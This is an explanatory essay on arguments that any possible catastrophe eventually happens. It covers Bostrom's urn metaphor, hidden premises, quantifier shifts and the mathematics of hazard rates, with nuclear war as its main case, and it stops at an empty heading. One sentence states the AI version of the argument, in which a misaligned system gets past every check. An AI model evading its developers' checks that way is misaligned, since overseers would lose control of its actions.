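# Hidden premises in arguments that any possible catastrophe eventually happens

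## What does the argument say, and who has used it?

The premises of an inevitability argument are that some catastrophe is possible and that the world remains exposed to it, and the conclusion is that it will eventually happen. People have argued this way about nuclear war, self-replicating nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. The best-known recent version is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human inventiveness to pulling balls out of a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet pulled out a black one, a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If the urn holds a black ball and research continues, Bostrom writes, "we will eventually reach it and pull it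 out".

Bostrom illustrates the black ball with an alternative history that begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass are enough, so any inventive science student could destroy a city. If nuclear physics were banned, the knowledge would leak or the ban would fail abroad, and among millions of people there would always be some who wanted to try.

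The certainty in "eventually" comes partly from picturing invention as drawing balls from an urn that holds a fixed number and so must run out. If the urn holds a thousand balls and one is black, the chance of having drawn the black one is 10 percent after a hundred draws and 100 percent after the last. But there may be no last invention, and inventors don't draw blind. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes the second objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom. He accepts random draws as a model for thought experiments but thinks they are a very crude model of real research. People could map the space of technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them where they are. He adds that the condition "technological development continues" is ambiguous, since Bostrom seems to have unsteered development in mind.

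Bostrom's official claim is more careful than the urn. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world is in that condition when three things are true of it:

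- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom names the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

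"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive that, and Bostrom has a separate, stronger version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or false, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also denies that it implies doom, because the world might leave the default condition, mainly through much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

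Bostrom defends a conditional, and concluding that "it will happen" takes a further step. Some paraphrases go part of the way to that conclusion. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes the hypothesis as the idea that ruin by ungovernable technology "may be near-inevitable" for intelligent species. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) also states a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two.

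The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow and the cryptographer Martin Hellman both said more bluntly that a standing risk of nuclear war means that war will eventually happen. Critics of nanotechnology warned that self-replicating nanosystems might eventually replace the human race. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions from a single release. He thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years in that scenario. The AI version of the argument is that developers will keep building more and stronger systems until a misaligned one gets past every check. A misaligned AI has aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

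### The premises

Possibility and exposure are too little to yield the conclusion. With its usual unstated premises filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. In every period, the chance that the catastrophe happens is above zero.
2. That chance does not shrink fast enough to leave a lasting prospect of escape.
3. The exposure never ends.
4. More and more people, groups and states become able to cause the catastrophe.
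5. Whatever people can build, somebody will build.
6. Defence lags behind attack.
7. No protective institution lasts.

Therefore the catastrophe will eventually happen.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to reach the conclusion without the other four. If they hold (defining "fast enough" precisely takes some mathematics), the chance of escaping for ever is zero, however many actors there are and however good the defences are. For example, two nuclear powers that never acquire a third rival, keep their arsenals for ever and run the same small chance of war each year satisfy the first three premises, so their chance of avoiding war for ever is zero.

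Premises 4 to 7 are claims about the world that people use to support premises 2 and 3. If the number of capable actors keeps growing, or defence keeps arriving late, the yearly chance of catastrophe may not fall. If institutions disappear, an exposure that seemed to be over may return. The claim that somebody will build whatever people can build, which is closely related to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, supports both premises. If it is true, people can't stay safe by leaving a dangerous technology unbuilt, and new dangers will appear as old ones fade.

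An objection to one of these four premises is therefore weaker than it may seem. Suppose a critic shows that the number of capable actors has stopped growing. That removes one reason to think the risk won't fall, but there may be others. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, for example, a handful of powerful states have strong incentives to shoot first, and the danger doesn't depend on capability spreading. Conversely, premise 4 can be true while the risk falls, for example if the number of capable actors doubles while the chance that any one of them tries falls tenfold.

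Statisticians call the chance in premises 1 and 2 a hazard rate, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a world has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century without the catastrophe. Hazard rates can also rise and fall, and most of the serious disagreement about inevitability is about how they will change.

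A terminal catastrophe can happen only once because it ends the civilization exposed to it. Extinction is the clearest case, while the death of 15 percent of humanity would not qualify. This makes the hazard rate hard to measure. An insurer can count past floods, but no civilization has a record of its own terminal catastrophes, so estimates have to come from near misses, models or judgement. One terminal catastrophe also prevents the others. If a nuclear war ends civilization in 2100, a pathogen that was otherwise certain to end it by 2300 no longer can. Separate inevitability arguments about several terminal catastrophes therefore can't all have true conclusions. At most, they could jointly support the conclusion that one of them will happen.

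Some people take comfort in humanity's survival, reasoning that if there were a really easy way to destroy the world, it would have happened by now. Nielsen discusses this reasoning as applied to ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes all the water it touches. Billions of years of random molecular motion have not produced ice-nine. But that motion has produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, and somebody who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous one. Long survival is therefore decent evidence against disasters likely to arise by chance, but much weaker evidence against disasters that somebody would have to design.

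### What "possible" means

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people can build it. In the sense an insurer would care about, a thing is possible if its chance of happening in a given year is high enough to matter.

Bostrom's bomb of glass, metal and a battery is logically possible but, as physicists now know, physically impossible. A plutonium bomb was physically possible in the Bronze Age but only became technically possible in 1945. The chance that somebody sets one off next year also depends on who has the bombs and what they want. Premise 1 depends on this yearly chance. While nobody can build a device, the hazard rate from it is exactly zero, even if it is physically possible.

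In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes sentences in the debate over nanotechnology and human enhancement that open with a "merely possible future" and by their second half treat it as "something inevitable". One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. The second half states a present need, as though the condition had already been met. Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. That warning led people to ask whether the trends would continue and what might stop them.

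The same slide is easy to construct for a catastrophe, though Nordmann was not writing about catastrophes. Someone could argue that a self-replicating machine would break no law of physics, so it is possible; that anything possible has some chance of happening in any year; and that one will therefore eventually be built. The middle step is faulty because it moves from physical possibility to a yearly chance without any evidence about builders, budgets or motives.

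"Possible" can also mean "possible for all anyone knows", and this sense causes an error of its own. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if careful work had left a 1 percent probability of ignition. At least for bombs of the same kind under the same conditions, the total risk would stay at 1 percent however many were exploded, because either the first one would ignite the atmosphere or none would. Treating the 1 percent as a separate chance for each explosion would wrongly give a 63 percent chance of disaster over a hundred tests. Doubt about whether something can happen at all does not accumulate over the years as a real recurring chance does. With technologies that nobody has built, a good part of the estimated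 risk may be doubt of this kind.

It can still be reasonable to act on a bare possibility. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol and, for fun, is about to fire it at his own head. He should heed a warning that it might be loaded, though he has no reason to think it is. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls any argument of this type a "mere possibility argument" and points out that there is no limit to how many people can produce, since almost any action might set off a conflict that ends in war. The pistol argument is a good one because it only advises the visitor what to do. It gives no reason to predict that the pistol is loaded, whereas the inevitability argument is supposed to support a prediction.

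One of the checks that Hansson proposes for mere possibility arguments is to look for an opposite outcome that is no less plausible. The obvious one here is that the world some day reaches a condition in which the catastrophe can no longer happen. If that escape also has a fixed chance in every year, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that it will eventually come about. The two outcomes exclude each other, so what matters is which comes first. If the catastrophe has a chance of one in a thousand each year and permanent escape a chance of one in a hundred, the odds are ten to one that escape comes first. Anyone who relies on premise 3, that the exposure never ends, is assuming that such an escape never comes, and has to argue for that separately.

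### The quantifier error

Consider two sentences:

- For every safeguard, there is something that beats it.
- There is something that beats every safeguard.

People often show that each defence could be defeated by some threat, then argue as though they had shown that one threat could defeat every defence. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift. Lee, in *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, gives the example of a university where each class has a teacher, from which it doesn't follow that one teacher takes all the classes. Similarly, perhaps each vaccine could be escaped by some virus, but it is a much stronger claim that a single virus could escape every vaccine, drug and quarantine.

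The version of this mistake that involves time is the more dangerous one here. "Every safeguard fails at some time" does not entail "at some time every safeguard fails". In symbols, with *F*(*s*, *t*) for "safeguard *s* fails at time *t*", ∀*s* ∃*t* *F*(*s*, *t*) does not entail ∃*t* ∀*s* *F*(*s*, *t*). For example, three night watchmen guarding a gate might each sleep through one night a week. If they stagger those nights, someone is always awake. If each picks his night at random every week, the chance that all three pick the same night is 1 in 49 in any given week, and the chance that the gate is unguarded at least once in a year is about two in three.

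So the argument can do without the fallacious step only if it assumes that the safeguards have some probability of failing together and that this probability doesn't shrink toward zero. Those assumptions are premises 1 and 2. The same fallacy can arise with premise 7. Even if every protective institution eventually ends, there may never be a day without one, because a successor may take over before the old one goes.

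### The principle of plenitude

The idea that whatever can happen will happen is much older than talk of hazard rates. The historian Arthur Lovejoy named it the principle of plenitude in 1936. Hintikka, in *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"*, gives a crude form, "in the long run everything possible happens", and a more guarded one, that no possibility can stay unfulfilled through an infinity of time. Lovejoy held that Plato accepted the principle and Aristotle did not; Hintikka thinks the truth is closer to the opposite. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas relied on something like it in the Third Way, one of his arguments for the existence of God. In the translation quoted in Robson's *Reconsidering the Necessary Beings of Aquinas's Third Way* (2012), Aquinas says that what "is possible not to be at some time is not", and infers that if everything were like that, there could once have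 been nothing. Lee uses this inference as an example of the quantifier shift, because it moves from each thing having its own time of not existing to a single time when none of them exist. The charge is open to dispute because "some time" can be read in several ways, as Weigel explains in *The Third Way* (2025).

The standard objection to plenitude, the principle that every possibility eventually comes true, is that it makes whatever never happens impossible. *How to save Aristotle from modal collapse* (2013) explains that, for Aristotle, this would make everything necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999), medieval theologians came to think of God as choosing among alternative histories, so the histories he passes over are still possible. Aristotle's own example of an unrealized possibility is a coat that somebody could cut in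 half but that wears out first. Similarly, the owners of a nuclear arsenal might be able to use it on any day for a thousand years and then dismantle it unused, and nuclear war would have been possible throughout. Anyone who argues that the war must happen has to show how likely it is in each year and that the years do not run out.

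## When does a repeated small risk become a certainty?

Given unlimited time, a recurring risk is certain to strike if the yearly chances add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number, and the risk isn't certain to strike in any single year, the chance that it never strikes is above zero. This is exactly what "fast enough" means in premise 2. A risk can stay above zero every year forever and still probably never strike.

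### The rule for lasting survival

Write hₜ for the hazard rate in year t. The world gets through year 1 with probability 1 − h₁. Having done so, it gets through year 2 with probability 1 − h₂, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is therefore the product

Sₙ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Sₙ never rises as n grows, because no factor is larger than 1, and it can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. That limit is the long-run survival probability, the chance that the catastrophe never happens. It is above zero exactly when every hₜ is below 1 and the cumulative risk, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, is finite.

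The proof has two halves. For the first, Balázs, in *A product-sum lemma*, uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ, which holds for every number x. Applying it to each factor and multiplying gives

Sₙ ≤ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and so must the chance of survival.

For the second half, suppose the sum is finite and every hₜ is below 1. Then there is some year N after which the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a world that survives through year N has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. The chance of surviving through year N is also above zero, because it involves a finite number of years and none of them is sure to be fatal. The overall chance of lasting for ever is the product of these two chances,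 so it is above zero.

Cumulative risk is the sum of the yearly risks, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. At 1 percent a year for 200 years, the sum is 2, while the chance that the catastrophe has happened by then is 87 percent.

When risk varies smoothly over time, the sum becomes an integral, and the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−∫h), where h is the hazard rate and the integral runs from 0 to t. The review *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) gives both forms. If the integral stays finite however large t becomes, some share of the population never fails. Statisticians sometimes call this share the cure fraction, which in a medical trial would be the patients who never relapse.

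The standard definition of a hazard rate can introduce a hidden premise. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) points out that it requires the cumulative hazard to rise without bound, which guarantees that every lifetime ends. This is harmless when reliability engineers study light bulbs, but anyone who applies the same definition to a civilization has assumed that its end is inevitable before looking at any evidence.

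### Why the years need not be independent

Popular explanations of repeated risk often use coin flips, which are independent. Years are not, since a bad scare in one year may make leaders more careful in the next, but the product formula still holds. Each hₜ is already conditional on survival so far, and multiplying conditional chances in order is valid for any events, however much they depend on each other. If a near miss in year 10 makes year 11 safer, that possibility lowers h₁₁, which is an average over all the histories in which the world is still there after ten years, some with a near miss and some without.

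When chances are not conditional, their sum can be infinite without making the event certain. Durham University's *Probability II* lecture notes contain a simple example, in which every event in an infinite series is the same event. If that event has a 1 percent chance, the chances add up to infinity, but the chance that anything ever happens is still 1 percent. Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere had this form, with h₁ at 1 percent and every later hₜ at zero.

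In a subtler case from the same notes, a number X is picked at random between 0 and 1, only once, and the nth event happens if X is less than 1/n. Starting from n = 2, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and they add up to infinity. But if X is at least 1/2, none of the events happens. A civilization facing dangers of this kind would have an even chance of escaping all of them, because each new danger could destroy only a civilization that the previous one would already have destroyed.

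The theorems usually cited for "whatever has a chance will happen" are the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli stated in the early twentieth century. If the chances of an infinite list of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen. Independence is a strong assumption for wars or accidents. Chung and Erdős, in *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, credit Borel with noticing that one can avoid it by adding up the chance of each event given that none of the earlier ones has happened. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, those conditional chances are the hazard rates.

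The finite-sum lemma doesn't help with a terminal catastrophe, because it shows only that an event happens finitely often, and a terminal catastrophe can happen at most once anyway. Its unconditional chances are the chances, as seen from today, that it happens in year 1, in year 2 and so on. These outcomes exclude one another, so their chances can't add up to more than 1, and a finite sum doesn't show whether the catastrophe is certain. With a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the unconditional chances are 1 percent, 0.99 percent, 0.98 percent and so on, and they add up to exactly 1, while the hazard rates add up to infinity.

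### How fast is fast enough?

The table shows six ways a yearly risk might change over time. The median wait is the time it takes for the cumulative chance of catastrophe to reach one half.

| Risk in year n | Chance within 100 years | Chance of ever happening | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 100% | 69 years |
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% | 100% | 693 years |
| 0.01/n | 5.1% | 100% | about 10³⁰ years |
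| 1%, falling by a fifth each year | 4.9% | 4.9% | never reaches one half |
| The same, but never below 0.01% | 5.6% | 100% | about 6,500 years |
| 0.01/n² | 1.6% | 1.6% | never reaches one half |

Most people have a constant risk in mind. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* carefully states that even a very low annual likelihood of nuclear war leads to near certainty over enough years, provided that the likelihood is "nondecreasing". The claim would be false without that condition, and the condition is demanding, since a median wait of 693 years assumes that nothing reduces the danger for seven centuries. Martin Hellman, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, limits his estimate of nuclear risk to the coming year because major events would change the risk appreciably over a million years.

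If the risk of catastrophe in year n is 0.01/n, it is 1 percent in the first year, 0.5 percent in the second and 0.01 percent in the hundredth. The yearly risk falls toward zero, yet catastrophe is certain eventually because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. That sum grows slowly, by about 0.7 of a percentage point each time the elapsed time doubles. The chance of catastrophe reaches one half only after about a hundred doublings, or roughly 10³⁰ years. A civilization that had faced this risk since the universe began, about 14 billion years ago, would still have had a 79 percent chance of surviving until now. In such a case, "it will eventually happen" is true but gives no one a reason to act.

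If the risk in year n is 0.01/n² instead of 0.01/n, catastrophe is no longer certain. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so the total risk over all time is about 1.6 percent, most of it in the first year.

The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes an example from Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first hydrogen bomb. In it, the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and each year people cut it to 80 percent of what it was the year before. Since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5, the total risk for all time is about 5 percent, and almost nine tenths of that falls in the first ten years. The total stays this low even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

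Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if their product stays above zero, and compares such sequences by their "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's level of danger that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If each year's risk is b times the previous year's, that number is 1/(1 − b). Garwin's world, where b is 0.8, therefore faces five years at risk. A world in which the risk falls by only a hundredth each year faces 100, but if its first-year risk is 1 percent, it still has a 37 percent chance of lasting for ever.

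If a risk falls too slowly, catastrophe is still certain, and in practice it can be impossible to tell whether the risk is falling fast enough. Suppose the risk in year n is either 0.01/n or 0.01/n¹·⁰¹. After a thousand years, the chance that catastrophe has happened is 7.2 percent under the first formula and 7.0 percent under the second. Nobody could tell the two apart from a historical record, yet catastrophe is eventually certain under the first, while under the second there is a 37 percent chance that it never happens. Whether a catastrophe is strictly inevitable can therefore depend on how the risk behaves in the extremely distant future, about which nobody has any evidence. The chance of catastrophe within a stated period, such as the next two centuries, is much easier to argue about, and it is usually what people want to know.

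If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, the catastrophe is again certain to happen eventually. Suppose Garwin's yearly risk falls by a fifth each year until it reaches one in ten thousand and then stays there. The first hundred years look much the same as before, but the catastrophe is now certain, with a median wait of about 6,500 years. With a floor of one in a million, the median wait is around 640,000 years. When the floor is low, its level roughly determines how long the wait is.

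Eubanks uses data storage to show how a floor on the yearly risk can undo the benefit of added precautions. Somebody keeps data on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing in any year. Each year the owner adds another drive in a separate place and replaces any that have failed. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, and each added drive halves the chance of that. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29 percent chance of lasting for ever. But if there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives together, such as a giant comet striking the Earth, the chance of the data lasting for ever is zero.

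The danger can also be intermittent. If one year in each century carries a 1 percent risk and the other 99 carry none, the risks still add up to infinity, and the median wait for the catastrophe is 6,900 years. This matters for any argument that a danger has passed. A long safe period adds nothing to the cumulative risk, but the total is still infinite if the danger keeps returning at the same strength.

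Whether real risks fall the way Garwin supposed is a question of evidence, but the arithmetic shows that a risk that never reaches zero does not by itself make the catastrophe certain.

### When nobody knows the rate

All of these cases treat the hazard rate as known, and for terminal catastrophes it isn't. Suppose the yearly risk is constant, and that somebody thinks it equally likely to be zero or 1 percent. The chance of surviving n years is then

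½ + ½ × 0.99ⁿ,

which settles at one half.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence about which rate is true. A world with no risk is certain to survive a century, while a world with a 1 percent annual risk has a 37 percent chance. After 100 quiet years, the probability that the rate is 1 percent drops from 50 percent to about 27 percent, and the estimated hazard for the next year is about 0.27 percent. After 500 quiet years, the estimated hazard is below 0.01 percent. The estimated hazards have a finite sum, as the rule for lasting survival requires, even though neither possible rate changes.

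In this example, the catastrophe can be avoided forever only if the rate is exactly zero. If the only possible rates were 1 percent and one in a million, the catastrophe would be certain, because either rate guarantees it eventually. In general, when the rate is constant but unknown, the probability that the catastrophe never happens equals the probability that the rate is zero. Anyone who accepts that the rate is constant and is sure it is above zero has therefore accepted that the catastrophe is inevitable, however unsure they are of the exact rate.

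The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a case that puts no special weight on a risk of zero. He imagined drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back, with every proportion of black balls equally likely at the outset. If drawing a black ball is the catastrophe and q is its chance on each draw, the chance of surviving n draws is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all q from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). That is 9 percent for ten draws and 1 percent for 99, and it approaches zero as n grows. After n safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). This estimated risk keeps falling but, like 0.01/n, it falls too slowly to keep the chance of surviving forever above zero.

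Laplace's assumption is a pessimistic one for catastrophes, because it gives the first period an even chance of being the last. The result also depends on the length of the period. The chance of surviving the next hundred years is one half if the period is a century, but 1 in 101 if it is a year. Only the choice of period differs between the two calculations, which is a good reason not to treat either number as an estimate of the actual chance of survival.

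The chance of survival also depends on whether the dangers share one unknown rate. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) consider a civilization that faces N separate threats, and treat every probability of surviving each threat, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Before they consider further evidence, the chance of surviving all the threats is 1/2ᴺ. For ten threats that is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 11 for ten of Laplace's periods. The chances differ because surviving early periods with a single unknown rate is evidence that later ones are safe too, while surviving one of N unrelated threats is no evidence about the next.

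A milder version assumes the yearly rate is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 percent. Ord's formula for such cases gives a 63 percent chance of surviving a century, 10 percent for a thousand years and 1 percent for ten thousand. If the rate were known to be 0.5 percent, the average of that range, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be under 1 percent. Uncertainty about a constant rate makes long survival much more likely than it would be at the average rate, but the chance of surviving forever is still zero.

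### Learning that a risk is low and making it low

The estimated rate falls in these examples because of a general property of mixtures. If members of a population have different constant failure rates, the failure rate of the whole population declines over time, because members with higher rates tend to fail first and those with lower rates make up a growing share of the survivors. Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2015), in *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions*, trace this observation to Proschan's 1963 work on the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of airplanes.

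The paper's own data are monthly lists of the ten most popular Google searches in various categories, over 114 months. A model with two constant dropout rates fits the time searches stay on the lists very well. About 26 percent of searches drop out at a rate of 1.5 percent a month, and the other 74 percent at 43 percent a month. The average dropout rate falls from about 32 percent a month at the start to about 2 percent after a year, even though each search's rate stays constant in the model. In the long run, the average approaches the lower rate of 1.5 percent.

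The same mathematics applies to uncertainty about a single object, with possible rates in place of members of a population. Ord uses this to explain much of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer still to go. For example, a book that has been in print for forty years will probably outlast one that came out last spring. Ord shows that such things needn't grow more robust with age, though the writer Nassim Taleb took the effect as a sign that they do. An atom of an unknown radioactive isotope doesn't become more stable over time, but the longer it goes without decaying, the more likely it is to be of a stable kind. Ord calls this increase in robustness evidential rather than causal.

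An object's expected remaining lifetime can lengthen with age even while the hazard it faces grows. Ord finds that this happens when the hazard grows in proportion to time, or to any fixed power of it, and the scale of the risk is unknown, with every scale up to some maximum equally likely, including scales arbitrarily close to zero. Longer survival is evidence that the scale is small, and this evidence outweighs the growth in the hazard. The effect disappears only when the hazard grows exponentially or faster. A long period without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with a danger that has been increasing throughout.

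In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) apply the Lindy effect to signals from extraterrestrial civilizations. They reason that civilizations that have had enough energy to transmit for a long time will probably be able to continue. This is plausible for a population of transmitters, because those without enough energy would have gone silent, but it doesn't show that any particular civilization is becoming safer.

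Garwin's case shows that the two explanations can give practically identical survival curves. In his version, people work every year to cut the risk by a fifth. In another world, nobody works to reduce the risk, but there is a 5 percent chance that a hidden doomsday device exists. If it does, it has a 20 percent chance of going off each year. The risk in the first year is therefore 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent. Each quiet year makes it less likely that the device exists, so the estimated risk falls by about a fifth, and the total risk for all time is 5 percent.

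*An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) proves a result about the part of human mortality that fades with age after birth. Selection among people who carry different sets of constant-rate "clocks" can explain a falling hazard if and only if the hazard is completely monotone, meaning that it falls, the fall slows down, the slowing itself slows down, and so on without end. A risk that shrinks by a constant factor meets that condition.

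If yearly effort made the risk low, stopping the effort may bring it back, but stopping does no harm if there was never a device. A century without disaster is evidence only about the arrangements that existed during that century, so we can infer little from it about a weapon that arrives in the next one. Ord suggests close inspection or repeated experiments to tell whether a thing has improved or was robust all along. Nobody can run a civilization through the same century twice, so only inspection is possible for terminal catastrophes.

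### Several catastrophes at once

The principle of plenitude does hold in one setting, where independent trials go on forever and an outcome has the same chance above zero in each. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, the outcome then happens infinitely often. In the familiar illustration, a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever produces the works of Shakespeare. The Durham notes use the word "banana" instead. With 50 keys, the chance that a given block of six letters spells it is one in 50⁶, or about one in 16 billion, but an immortal monkey with an unbreakable typewriter will certainly type it eventually.

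If the typewriter also has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking permanently in each block, the monkey will almost certainly never type "banana". The chance that the word appears before the machine breaks is about 1 in 16,000, even though the chance of typing it in any given block is unchanged while the machine still works.

A catastrophe that ends civilization prevents any other from doing so later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization each year and a nuclear war has a 0.9 percent chance, and ignore the possibility of both in the same year. If either were the only risk, it would be certain to happen eventually. Together, the two risks add up to 1 percent a year. For the pandemic to strike in year n, civilization must first survive both risks for n − 1 years, so the chance is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.001. Adding this up over all years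 gives 0.001/0.01, or 10 percent. The pandemic therefore has a 90 percent chance of never happening, even though its yearly chance stays the same for as long as civilization lasts.

The claim that every possible catastrophe eventually happens is false for terminal catastrophes, because the first to occur prevents the rest. This is true even if each risk stays constant for as long as anyone is there to face it. The hazards add together, so lasting survival depends on their total, including dangers that don't exist yet. If each decade brought a new technology with a 1 percent chance of ending civilization when it was introduced and no risk afterward, the hazards would still sum to infinity over time. The median wait until civilization ended would be about 690 years.

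The addition also means, oddly, that removing one danger raises the chance that another will eventually end civilization. If diplomacy removed the nuclear risk in the two-danger example, the median wait for the end of civilization would rise from 69 years to 693, and the chance that a pandemic would eventually end it would rise from 10 percent to 100 percent.

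## What does the record of nuclear weapons show?

Nuclear war is the longest-running test of the inevitability argument. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, so by 2026 rival states had held nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. During that time, several people said how soon they expected one or how likely it was each year, and enough time has now passed to check some of those claims.

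In 1960, on the front page of the *New York Times*, C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody appeared to find this extravagant. The powers built more weapons instead, and by the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, but the war Snow predicted did not happen.

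Snow gave no yearly rate, but his prediction implies a rough one. If "certainty" means only a 90 percent chance within ten years, the risk was about 21 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of no war from 1960 to 2026 would be about one in four million. Either Snow was wrong about the risk, or the risk fell sharply soon after he spoke.

Some of Snow's contemporaries objected to this way of thinking, including Herman Kahn, a strategist who studied how to prevent, fight and survive a nuclear war. In *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), he wrote that many people believed the existing system must end in total annihilation, and that they liked a choice between a risk and certain disaster because it spared them from hesitating. Kahn thought this belief was itself harmful. People who assume the worst is inevitable prepare badly, since preparation seems useless, and they come under pressure either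 to concede too much or to start a preventive war. If he was right, believing the argument could raise the hazard rate.

### Nuclear roulette

Martin Hellman's version is more careful than Snow's, because he explains where the certainty is supposed to come from. His 1980s essay *Nuclear War* starts with a harmless game in which a gambler bets a dollar on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss until he wins. With unlimited money he is bound to finish a dollar ahead, and only about one gambler in a billion would need more than thirty tosses.

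In Hellman's next version, the player calls the same tosses but is shot at the first wrong guess. His chance of lasting thirty tosses is about one in a billion, and the game amounts to Russian roulette with a two-chambered revolver. With six chambers, or 600, the game lasts longer, but the player still ends up shot. Someone who plays once a day with 600 chambers has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month and an even chance of dying within fourteen months.

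Hellman compares the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to one pull of the trigger on a gun with two or three chambers, because President Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He compares less dangerous events to guns with more chambers. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 had only a small chance of starting a general war in Europe, but it did. Hellman counts every serious equipment failure, and every small war that touches the interests of the great powers, as another pull of the trigger. In December 1984, for example, a Soviet cruise missile strayed over Norway and Finland. American warning systems produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. One false alert lasted six minutes, at a time when some submarine-launched missiles could arrive in less than ten. He also includes the risks from people responsible for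 nuclear weapons who drink or take drugs, and from terrorists who might build a bomb from stolen material.

Each of these chances is small, but he argues that together they are no longer small over a year, and that over a century they make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

The addition is valid, but the essay gives no figures for the small chances, so it doesn't establish a timescale. For war to be 95 percent likely within a century, the risk has to average about 3 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, the figure Hellman later settled on, the chance over a century is 63 percent, which is alarming but well short of inevitable.

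Snow had treated drastic arms cuts as the way out, but Hellman thought they would help without being enough. He argued that halving the world's 50,000 weapons would leave 25,000 potential accidents, and that even if governments scrapped them all, people would still know how to build more and would feel tremendous pressure to do so in wartime. The arithmetic partly supports him. If halving the arsenals halved the yearly risk, the median wait for war would double, but war would still be certain eventually. He concluded that nations had to stop threatening force, stop fighting small wars, and give up what he called the mentality of war. That is a lot to ask, but unlike a single round of cuts, it might keep the risk falling.

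### Putting a number on the risk

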